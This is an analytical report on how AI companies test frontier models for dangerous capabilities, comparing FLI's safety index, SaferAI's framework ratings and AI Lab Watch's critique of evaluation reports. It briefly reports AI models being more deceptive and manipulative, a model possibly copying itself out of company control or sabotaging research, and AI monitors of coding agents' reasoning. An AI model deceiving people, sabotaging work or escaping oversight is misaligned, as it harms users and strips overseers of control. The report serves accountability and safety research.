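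Companies also differ in how much their decisions depend on tests. When they assess a model's ability to do AI research, they ask whether it could greatly speed up the development of more powerful models. Google DeepMind used a set of seven research tasks, leaving out two that needed internet access. OpenAI's tests included 41 real bugs from its own experiments and 20 problems that had each delayed senior staff by at least a day. Anthropic also ran such tests, but did not use them for the formal decision under its safety framework. It relied on its estimate of how quickly models' capabilities were growing and on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who considered how employees were using the model. This may be sensible if the tests have become too easy for the models, but outsiders can't easily check the officer's judgment.

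xAI published results without saying what would follow from them. Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor, but the company didn't assign it a level of risk in this area or any other. One reviewer said that xAI's assessment had "gaping holes", including the lack of any data on AI research.

Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Anthropic used the same benchmark to assess the cyber risk of Opus 4.7. FLI's staff didn't count Z.ai's result as a risk assessment, because the company presented it only as a measure of what GLM-5 can do.

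### Which version of the model they tested

A company can test one version of a model, then train it further and release a different version. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai told FLI that they had released the version that went through the final round of safety tests. Google DeepMind had made what it called very minor changes after testing Gemini 3.1 Pro. In its grading sheet, FLI credited Google DeepMind with describing these changes, though the company said in its survey answer that the model card did not mention them.

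Much of the evidence on Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from an earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model's card refers readers to that report, and Google DeepMind told FLI that it considers Gemini 3 Pro its most recent new flagship for the purposes of its safety framework. Readers can't easily tell exactly what testers did with the newer model, though reusing a method is reasonable when two models are similar.

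### How hard testers pushed the models

All four leading companies described giving their models tools and extra computing time or attempts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reported using "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Without these versions, a tester might mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. xAI mentioned using versions without safeguards but said little else about elicitation. FLI's staff found nothing from the remaining four companies.

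Details such as the number of attempts can greatly affect a result. OpenAI scored GPT-5.5's hacking puzzles by "pass@12", which counts a puzzle as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. "Pass@1" measures how often a single attempt succeeds. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, its expected score is 10% by pass@1 and about 72% by pass@12. The pass@12 score is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying. FLI's sheet lists ten trials per puzzle, scored by pass@1, as part of Anthropic's elicitation. The extra trials make the average more precise but don't give the model more chances to succeed.

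Fine-tuning is the most demanding technique on FLI's list. Testers train a model further on a narrow set of examples to make it as good as possible at a dangerous task. OpenAI told FLI that it hadn't done this with GPT-5.5. It argued that testing a helpful-only version was enough, because outsiders can't download the model and retrain it. OpenAI had fine-tuned gpt-oss, which anyone can download, to test its biological and cyber capabilities.

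This argument doesn't apply to DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai, which let anyone download their flagship models. By OpenAI's reasoning, these models need such tests most, but FLI's staff found no account of elicitation for biological or cyber tests from any of the three companies.

### Human uplift trials

The panel's first major criticism is that no company ran human uplift trials on the flagship models in the index. One reviewer called this "a big threat vector". The omission matters because growing a virus takes practical laboratory skills, which written questions measure poorly.

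Companies had run such trials on earlier models. Anthropic conducted two on Opus 4.6, the direct predecessor of Opus 4.7. One examined whether the model could act as an "expert creative biologist", and in the other, PhD-level experts had to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. For Google DeepMind, the grading sheet lists a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, coordinated and helped fund. The trial compared how well novices did physical laboratory work when given either several AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or internet access alone. FLI found no mention of a randomized uplift trial by OpenAI since the release of GPT-5's system card.

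The index's timing may make Anthropic look less active than it was. The company ran its trials on Opus 4.6 between the December and July editions, so both panels found that its current flagship had none. A company could reasonably argue that a trial on a similar recent model is good enough, since trials take time and new models appear every few months. That argument weakens as the gap between models grows, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is considerably older than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

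Google DeepMind also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro itself for manipulation, in a controlled experiment with human participants. The experiment compared how well the model changed participants' beliefs with a baseline that involved no AI. The largest odds ratio was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If 10 in 100 people changed their minds in the baseline group, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean about 29 in 100 did so with the model. Google DeepMind concluded that this was below its alert threshold.

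The panel's criticism still holds under FLI's definition, which concerns whether AI increases people's ability to cause harm. The participants in the manipulation study were the people being influenced, so the study did not measure whether Gemini made a would-be propagandist more effective. But its results partly address that question, and they are better evidence about manipulation than a written test would provide. A reader who saw only the panel's summary might wrongly conclude that no company had tested its flagship model in a controlled experiment with people.

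### Independent review and outside testing

Outside testing can't replace independent review. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Opus 4.7's hacking ability by having it attack a simulated corporate network, but this didn't show whether Anthropic's virology tests were sound.

The panel concluded that almost no company gets independent review of its evaluations, and FLI's grading sheet has "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. Auditors will get unredacted documents, and companies will have to publish a redacted copy of each audit report. But auditors will check whether the company followed its own safety framework, so they could confirm that it ran every test it had promised without deciding whether those tests were any good.

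Outside testing before release is more common. The next table summarizes what four companies disclosed about it, mainly in system cards and answers to FLI's survey.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | UK AISI | UK AISI, US CAISI, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and others | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and others |
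| Deepest access | Pre-release version, including its full written reasoning | Helpful-only version | Version with relevant safety filters off | Helpful-only version |
| Longest continuous access | Not specified | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not specified |
| Payment | Not specified | Offered to all testers; some decline | Paid for their time | Not specified |
| Publication of pre-release findings | Testers may publish after company review | Testers need OpenAI's approval | Company publishes its own summary | Not specified |

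US CAISI is the American government's counterpart to UK AISI. Apollo Research specializes in deception and scheming, Irregular in cybersecurity and SecureBio in biology. xAI's system card does not describe any outside testing, and Z.ai told FLI that it had commissioned none. FLI found no public mention of outside testing at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral.

Google DeepMind's testers had less access than those at OpenAI and Meta, because a model can still refuse harmful requests when its filters are off. None of the three companies reported letting testers fine-tune the model or examine its internal workings, the two highest levels of access in FLI's survey. The European Union's code of practice lists access to a model's internal activity as an example of what outside evaluators should receive.

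FLI's panel also objected that payment from developers limits testers' independence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told FLI that payment never depends on the results. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a tester may still hope to be hired again. The market also appears small. Apollo Research worked for three of the four companies, and Irregular and SecureBio each worked for two. OpenAI told FLI that UK AISI, US CAISI and METR have no financial ties to it and do not depend on it commercially, but gave no such assurance about the three private testers. METR did not test GPT-5.5 directly, citing limited capacity.

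Meta gave FLI no details of its ties to its testers, but in 2025 it bought 49% of one of them, Scale AI, which tested how well Muse Spark resists harmful requests.

Control over publication is probably a bigger problem than payment. The Illinois law lets developers pay their auditors, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the outcome, but it also requires developers to publish what the auditors find. Google DeepMind pays its testers and has the final say over what its model card reports about their work. OpenAI also has the final say over its system cards, and testers need its approval to publish findings from before a release, but not findings from tests they later run on the public version. OpenAI pointed out that METR had published one of its reviews and had said that OpenAI's redactions did not change its conclusions. Some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private,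 so not every gap in the public record is the company's choice.

Bug bounties let more people look for problems, though FLI gives credit mainly for bounties on a model's behavior. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a way past a model's safeguards that works on many different questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could use one to make GPT-5.5 answer five biology questions. Both companies require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Google's program, which pays up to $20,000, is open to almost anyone and lets researchers decide when to disclose what they find. Meta restricts its program to privacy and security problems, according to the grading sheet, although FLI elsewhere praises the program for covering catastrophic risks. xAI's program excludes the model's behavior, and FLI found no public program at the other four companies.

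### Testing before internal use

A company's employees often use a new model for weeks or months before the public can. During that time, the model may write the company's code and run its experiments with fewer restrictions than customers would face. Most of FLI's evidence concerns tests before public release because, as FLI explains in defining its indicator on dangerous-capability evaluations, companies disclose too little about internal use.

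OpenAI told FLI that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after broad use inside the company. It said this could matter because a model could plausibly copy itself out of the company's control or sabotage its research if it had high cyber capability, long-range autonomy and the inclination to do so. OpenAI rates GPT-5.5 as "High" for cyber capability but found no evidence that the model had the other two traits. The company has another AI model monitor its internal coding agents, including their written reasoning, and alert staff to suspicious actions.

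The panel recommended that OpenAI evaluate these risks before broad internal use. Meta reported that outsiders had finished testing Muse Spark before its employees used it widely. The panel's summary omits this answer and calls OpenAI the only company to disclose the timing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not specify their timing. OpenAI was therefore more open than either of them, but reviewers could also criticize what it disclosed.

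### What changed since December 2025

The panel made two of its three main criticisms in December as well. The Future of Life Institute reported then that no company had conducted human uplift trials or obtained truly independent reviews of its evaluations. It also found that the companies tested for too narrow a range of risks, and one reviewer noted that none assessed environmental harm. In July, a reviewer objected that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't explain how they choose which risks to test.

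Z.ai fell from D+ to F because in 2026 it commissioned no outside tests of its new flagship model before release. The previous December, FLI had praised the company for having outside evaluators test its model before wide internal use, and for being the only one that let them publish their results without censorship.

Meta disclosed more than before, while xAI disclosed less. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, but its safety report on Muse Spark runs to at least 70 pages, and it answered FLI's survey this time. xAI did not answer it, though it was one of five companies that had done so for the December edition. FLI's press release for that edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), called their participation "a win for transparency".

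The other declines are harder to explain. OpenAI fell from B to C+ even though FLI praised its broader set of evaluations. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud fell from D to F, but they had little to withdraw, since FLI had already advised both in December to start publishing basic model evaluations. The reviewers may have become stricter as models grew more dangerous, and the panel had lost two members and gained one.

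## What do SaferAI's ratings say about companies' promises to evaluate?

A few AI companies promise in detail how thoroughly and how often they will test their models. Almost none commit to a measurable level of danger at which they would act, and none promise outside evaluators the freedom to report what they find. In the December 2025 paper, Stelling and colleagues gave twelve companies' frameworks overall scores from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

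### What the raters read

SaferAI rates only the text of companies' safety frameworks. The first edition of its ratings, in October 2024, also used system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues dropped those sources because a wider search favors companies that publish a lot. They also point out that a system card may record something a company did once, while a framework commits the company to doing it every time. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangers nobody had listed in advance. If a company's framework doesn't mention such a practice, the raters can't tell whether the company does it regularly or has stopped, so they give no credit for it.

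The criteria come from an earlier SaferAI proposal that adapted other industries' methods to AI. Under it, a company first states how much risk it will accept, such as a less than 1% chance per year of causing over $500 million in economic damage. The company then pairs a risk threshold, set on a "key risk indicator" such as a model's test score, with a protection threshold, set on a "key control indicator" such as how often people get past the safeguards.

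SaferAI divides its 65 criteria into four dimensions. The last column of the table shows what a company would score if it matched the best framework on every criterion.

| Dimension | What a framework should contain | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to find known and unknown dangers and work out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | An acceptable level of risk, thresholds for danger and matching thresholds for safeguards | 17% | 28% |
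| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards, repeated testing and sharing of results | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who makes decisions, who challenges them, audits and public reporting | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 51% |

### How the scores combine

Raters score each criterion at 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it covers the subject in reasonable detail with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores.

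SaferAI then weights the criteria by how important it considers them. On thresholds for danger, Anthropic received 50% for describing them in words, 25% for putting numbers on them and 0% for tracking outside changes, such as attackers becoming more skilled. With weights of 45%, 45% and 10%, these scores average about 34%. The next table combines that result with three related scores.

| Part of Anthropic's framework | Score | Weight | Points |
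|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for danger | 34% | 30% | 10 |
| Thresholds for safeguards | 24% | 30% | 7 |
| Evidence that the two together keep risk acceptable | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| Commitment to pause | 50% | 20% | 10 |
| Total | | | 29 |

This 29% has a weight of 65% in Anthropic's score for risk analysis and evaluation. The other 35% is for how well the company defines acceptable risk, for which it got 7%. Its score for the dimension is therefore 21%. The four dimensions count equally, so Anthropic's scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% give it an overall score of 34%.

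The overall rating involves so much averaging that even a large improvement in one promise hardly changes it. If Anthropic put a number on every threshold and its score on that criterion rose from 25% to 100%, its overall rating would go up by less than two points. The criteria behind the table above together make up about 16% of the overall rating, and those on repeated testing, monitoring and sharing results make up another 12.5%. The overall rating is therefore a poor guide to what a company has promised about evaluations, and the individual criteria are more useful.

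### What companies promise about testing

| Promise | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for danger, in words | 50% (Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI) | 25% or 10% |
| Thresholds for danger, in numbers | 25% (Amazon, Anthropic, Magic, OpenAI) | 10% or 0% |
| A pause if safeguards fall short | 50% (Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI) | 25% or less |
| Elicitation that matches what real attackers could do | 90% (OpenAI) | Anthropic and Microsoft 75%; five companies 0% |
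| A regular schedule of tests | 100% (Anthropic) | Naver 90%; seven companies 10% or less |
| Allowance for improvements made after training | 50% (Anthropic, Microsoft) | Seven companies 10% or less |
| Outside replication of capability tests | 50% (Anthropic) | OpenAI and xAI 25% |
| Sharing of test results | 77% (Anthropic) | OpenAI and Microsoft 64%; lowest score 0% |
| Freedom for outside evaluators to report findings | 0% | All 0% |

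The criterion on numbers is hard to meet because it covers every risk in the framework. One of the most precise thresholds is OpenAI's for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross it by producing "a generational model improvement", such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining this pace for several months. An outsider with access to OpenAI's records could check that. But most of OpenAI's other thresholds have no such figures, and the company received 25%.

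Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for AI that was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress from the rates of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 kept "substantially accelerating" but dropped the 2x and replaced the dates with "historical rates". A company that doubled its pace of research could now argue more easily that it hadn't crossed the threshold. SaferAI lowered Google DeepMind's score for its thresholds because of these and similar changes.

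Companies also need to say what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeed. The raters may have been generous to xAI on pausing. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable". The raters called this heavily hedged but gave it 50%, the same score as OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its highest threshold. OpenAI lost points because it didn't say whether it would withdraw a model it had already released.

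Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if competitors do. Anthropic wrote in its framework that it might lower its requirements if another developer had equally dangerous models without equivalent protection, because its own models would then add little risk. If several companies reason this way, each can cite the others while standards fall everywhere. But the Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage while less careful ones go ahead.

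The strongest promises are about elicitation, which means drawing out a model's abilities, and the timing of tests. OpenAI got 90% for describing several elicitation methods. Anthropic was the only company to score 100%, for promising to repeat its tests at fixed intervals and after set increases in the computing power used for training. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. These schedules matter because better tools and further training can make a model more dangerous after its first round of tests. METR lists concrete timelines for evaluation among the common elements of safety frameworks, but SaferAI's scores show that most companies' timelines are vague or missing.

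Companies promise much less about outside scrutiny of their evaluations. No framework scored above 25% for outside review of its test plans, and the leading companies kept discretion over whether to let outsiders repeat their capability tests. Every company scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators write reports without interference.

### How current and how exact are the scores?

According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, so the scores in the December 2025 paper are no longer current. The paper's scores differ little from the ratings SaferAI released in July 2025, which Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered. Anthropic went from 35% in July 2025 to 34% in the paper and Meta from 22% to 21%, while OpenAI stayed at 33% and Google DeepMind at 20%.

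Small differences between companies' ratings mean little. In the paper's main results, OpenAI leads Meta in risk analysis and evaluation by 28% to 27%, but in its appendix Meta leads by 30% to 25%. The entire reversal comes from a one-step difference in each company's score on the pause criterion. Both companies have 50% in the main text, while the appendix gives Meta 75% and OpenAI 25%. SaferAI probably changed its mind about these scores without updating the appendix.

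The frameworks have changed more than the ratings have. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but by June 2026 Anthropic was using version 3.2, and Google DeepMind and Meta had also published new versions of their frameworks. OpenAI had not revised its framework since April 2025, and xAI had not revised its own since August 2025, so the paper is a better guide to those two companies than to the others.

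According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, arguing that some promises only make sense if other companies match them. It also turned some security measures into recommendations for the whole industry. It did not lower its existing protections, and it now publishes regular Risk Reports that assess overall risk. By SaferAI's criteria, Anthropic should lose points for dropping the pause commitment and could gain some for the reports. Anthropic published its reasons at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with changes that xAI and Google DeepMind made without clear justification.

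### Promises and practice

A company can do less than it commits to in its framework. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, even though it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. It published a new framework the following month, and SaferAI gave the new framework 75% for its commitments to tell the public about risks.

A company can also do more than it promises. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 43% for sharing test results, partly because its framework doesn't commit it to publishing them. But DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in all five risk areas that FLI checked, and it published results.

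Stelling and colleagues accept that their scores can mislead in both directions. But they argue that companies ought to promise the practices in the criteria publicly, so a low score describes the document fairly even if the company behaves better. They also reject the excuse that detailed promises create legal liability, since a framework is partly meant to hold companies to account. These are good reasons to use the ratings as a guide to what regulators and the public can enforce, but measuring how safely a company operates would require audits.

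A dispute over OpenAI's framework shows why the wording matters. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI defended a release by calling its framework "ambiguous". OpenAI said that safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) applied only if the model was also capable of long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had no robust way to test. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. No independent body had the authority to settle the question before release. A measurable threshold would have left less room for dispute, but only if OpenAI had a test for it.

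Small companies may find it easier to promise a lot. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. These companies may have better ideas, or they may be less likely to build a model that triggers their commitments. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24% and scored 90% for promising annual outside audits. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

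### Do other industries' standards fit?

All twelve companies scored 0% for stating acceptable risk as a probability multiplied by a severity. An airline regulator can estimate the chance of an engine failure from millions of flights, but nobody has comparable records of attacks carried out with AI, so a company that named a probability today would largely be guessing. The argument for naming one anyway is that outsiders could challenge the figure and would notice if the company later relaxed it.

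*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues more broadly that existing standards for managing AI risk were written for narrow systems, and that the new practices at frontier companies often conflict with established risk management. Standards also change more slowly than AI models. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares five companies' frameworks with international standards, describes the standards as the product of decades of experience, with reviews every few years. AI companies release new flagship models every few months.

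SaferAI calls its criteria aspirational and doesn't claim that a company could score 100% today. Stelling and colleagues argue that AI needs more planning than older industries did, because those industries learned from accidents and some AI accidents could be irreversible. The standards borrowed from those industries seem to fit some subjects better than others. In their results, a company that copied its peers' best practices would score 75% on governance, where it could adopt risk committees and audits like a bank's, but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, where the methods may not exist yet. A low governance score is therefore easier to blame on a company's choices than a low score for thresholds.

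How bad a company looks also depends on the benchmark. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies against 42 policies in British government guidance, and the leader met 82% of them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses SaferAI's criteria with a different scale. Its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), an evidence sheet for FLI's July 2025 index, reproduced SaferAI's criteria, weights and scores. In 2026, FLI's own panel did the grading and gave Anthropic's newer framework a B-. A reader could easily take 34% for a failing grade and a B- for a good one.

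The Centre for the Governance of AI has proposed a less detailed alternative. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, sets out seven criteria, each graded from A to F, with 21 indicators to make them more concrete. The criteria fall into three categories: whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung hoped that grades would encourage companies to compete on safety, and that regulators would start building the skills to judge frameworks before the law required it.

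Stelling and colleagues object that broad criteria such as "robustness" don't tell a company what to do. They expect a framework that scores well on their 65 criteria to score well on the rubric too. This may not always hold because, as they acknowledge, they check whether a framework describes a process without judging whether the process is any good. A company could define precise thresholds and link each one to a safeguard, but set every threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. Its framework would do well on several of SaferAI's criteria, but a competent grader using the rubric should mark it down for effectiveness. That grader would need to know what level of capability is dangerous, which experts dispute. The paper that introduced the rubric did not test it on any company's framework.

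## Did AI Lab Watch find that evaluation reports support companies' safety claims?

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) compared what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic claimed about their newest models with the test results these companies had published, and found that the results usually didn't establish the claims. In one case, a model matched or beat human experts on most of its biology tests, but the company still judged it to be below the danger threshold without explaining why.

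### The scorecard and its numbers

Some early readers of the 2024 scorecard objected that it focused too much on AI systems escaping human control and gave Google too little credit for its long experience with computer security. Stein-Perlman wrote the May 2025 replacement from scratch.

The new version had seven categories of criteria. Stein-Perlman weighted both criteria and categories by how much they currently mattered for safety and how much they revealed about a company. Risk assessment had the largest weight, at 27%. To score well there, a company had to run dangerous-capability evaluations and uplift experiments, and prepare to check whether its models would behave well when the stakes were high. The category on sharing risk information, weighted at 8%, covered what companies disclosed about incidents, risks and capabilities. The other five categories were preventing scheming (21%),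 supporting safety research (14%), preventing misuse (12%), preparing for extreme security (12%) and planning (6%).

The table gives the scores that AI Lab Watch (2025) showed on July 13, 2025. They do not apply to the companies' current models.

| Company | Risk assessment | Sharing risk information | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% | 35% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 29% | 13% | 21% |
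| OpenAI | 32% | 32% | 17% |
| Meta | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| xAI | 1% | 28% | 3% |
| Microsoft | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Anthropic earned about 12 of its 27 points for risk assessment. xAI scored almost as high as OpenAI on sharing risk information but close to zero on risk assessment.

Stein-Perlman wrote on the site, "I endorse the words more than the numbers". Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed a lot of real information, which a more cautious design would lose. One of the site's designers added that the numbers helped readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose. Another commenter asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant, and nobody in the thread answered. Readers can't tell from a score of 44% for risk assessment whether Anthropic's tests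 were good enough to show that a particular model was safe.

### Claims, results and the step between them

On the companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, Stein-Perlman read companies' evaluation reports and asked what each company claimed its model couldn't do, what results it reported, and whether those results implied the claim.

Most of the problems were in the last step, where companies drew safety conclusions from their test results. OpenAI, for example, said its models lacked dangerous cyber capabilities partly because they couldn't "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking puzzles. But Deep Research, an OpenAI system for long research tasks, solved 70% of them without internet access. OpenAI didn't say what score would have counted as sufficient, so readers couldn't judge whether 70% was a safe result. It would be reassuring if real attacks required much more skill than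 the puzzles, but alarming if many working criminals would score lower.

Stein-Perlman had argued in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a September 2024 post, that companies should instead set thresholds in advance, low enough to leave a safety buffer. The buffer allows for capabilities that testers fail to bring out, and for better techniques that people may discover after release.

### OpenAI's o3 and biology

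A model met OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological risk if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of this threshold, which meant they hadn't reached it.

OpenAI reported four tests of o3's biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On the first, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was close to saturation, the point at which a test is too easy to distinguish strong models from each other. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts.

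These results don't imply the claim, and on their face they count against it. A novice would seem to gain a lot from a model that troubleshoots experiments as well as an expert. OpenAI could have argued that a novice with o3 would still fail in the lab, and that may well have been true. But as Stein-Perlman pointed out, OpenAI didn't explain how it reached its conclusion, how it thought test scores translated into help for a novice, or what result would have changed its mind. A human uplift trial could have tested the argument directly, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists none for OpenAI.

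Stein-Perlman did not claim to have shown that o3 was dangerous. The complaint was that OpenAI's evidence couldn't rule it out.

### Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and biology

Anthropic released Opus 4 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4, in May 2025. It couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, so it released that model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards. It said Sonnet 4 was below the threshold for those safeguards.

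Anthropic published much more evidence than OpenAI had, including a controlled trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. A trial this small can detect only a large effect, but no other company on the Future of Life Institute's list had run one.

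Stein-Perlman objected that readers couldn't infer the claim about Sonnet 4 from this evidence. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests determined its conclusion. Stein-Perlman called two of the thresholds "absurd", including the one for the uplift trial. Anthropic also repeatedly stressed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. This proves little, because Anthropic suspected that Opus 4 was over the line, and a weaker model could be over it too.

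When Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, it said its models had become too good at LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, for the results to rule out danger. In its Claude 4 report, Anthropic said the new models scored below the threshold on LAB-Bench, but didn't mention that it had earlier set the test aside.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research institute Epoch AI, was more favorable to Anthropic, finding that the company was largely justified in activating ASL-3. That supports Anthropic's cautious decision on Opus 4 but neither supports nor weakens the claim about Sonnet 4. Epoch AI also found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. It was uncertain what such tests imply about real-world risk.

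### When a low score isn't reassuring

Google DeepMind's cyber results for Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to supporting its claim. The model solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges in a new set, enough to pass the company's early-warning threshold. DeepMind said the model still struggled with most of the hard challenges and hadn't reached the critical level. Stein-Perlman thought the tests were good and the scores low enough to suggest that DeepMind was right.

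The doubt here was whether DeepMind had elicited the model's full ability. DeepMind had barred internet access during the hacking puzzles for security reasons, and it mentioned no other tools in its report. It also didn't report how many attempts the model got, though Stein-Perlman had heard it was at least ten. With better tools, the model might have solved more than four puzzles.

Meta ran a set of cyber tests, got low scores, and concluded that existing language models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defense. When other researchers let the models reason step by step and use tools, the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepted that Meta's model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's reasoning would also have cleared a dangerous one.

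Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7, on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR had earlier reported 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks, and the difference between its score and Anthropic's was ten times the difference between the two models. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because the infrastructure differed. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, but admitted in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025) that he had not investigated how METR calculated its figure.

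In the last example, Google DeepMind changed only the scoring. It first reported about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, counting a single attempt. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72.

Stein-Perlman called these examples "cherry-picked" and said that companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. The examples prove that a reported score can be far too low, but not how often this happens. The post's broader statement, that models are substantially more capable than reported, is therefore less well supported than its criticism of particular claims, which anyone can check by reading the reports.

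### Replies and doubts

A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) independently reached much the same view, writing that reasoning "explicitly linking a given evaluation or experimental procedure to the risk" was usually absent. The STREAM comparison of that spring's reports, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, had judged them comparatively detailed. The two findings are compatible, since a company can describe a test in full without explaining why the result means the model is safe.

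A commenter on the June post offered the most substantial defense of the companies, arguing that very high thresholds were probably necessary. Existing tests didn't require a model to remember things over a long project or keep learning as it worked, and the commenter thought this explained much of the gap between test scores and real usefulness. A model could beat experts on the tests and still be of little help to a terrorist. If this is right, o3's scores are less worrying than they look, but the tests are also weak evidence for or against danger, and a company that believed this should have said so. The commenter couldn't see how Anthropic had decided that one of its two models might be dangerous and the other wasn't.

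Another commenter called the critique circular, because someone has to decide what a good evaluation is before finding that companies fall short. This objection has some force against the complaints about elicitation, but less against the central test, which is whether a company explains how its own results support its own claim.

People inside the companies said little publicly in response. An unnamed Anthropic employee disagreed with Stein-Perlman about how to score SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Anthropic had planned to allow ten attempts, reasoning that a model that passes 10% of the time can probably be improved to pass much more often, but it later counted only single attempts. Stein-Perlman preferred the earlier plan, but called the employee reasonable and admitted not being able to state the opposing view well enough to satisfy someone who held it.

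Stein-Perlman went further in a reply beneath the post, conceding under the heading "So what?" that dangerous-capability evaluations might not matter much, because companies' results seemed unlikely to affect their safeguards or release decisions. Still, the post's main request was that companies publish their results, explain how they interpret them and say what would change their minds, which "should be easy".

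### The claims change

Within three months, the companies had largely stopped making the biology claim that Stein-Perlman had criticized. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all now said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. The companies argued that safeguards made the models safe to release.

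The same test applies to this new claim, but the claim needs different evidence. The company has to show that its filters stop people from getting dangerous help through its service, and that its security prevents theft of the model, since a thief could switch the filters off. Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence about their filters, though not a complete argument for safety. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its filters, and xAI said it had "deployed filters" without describing them.

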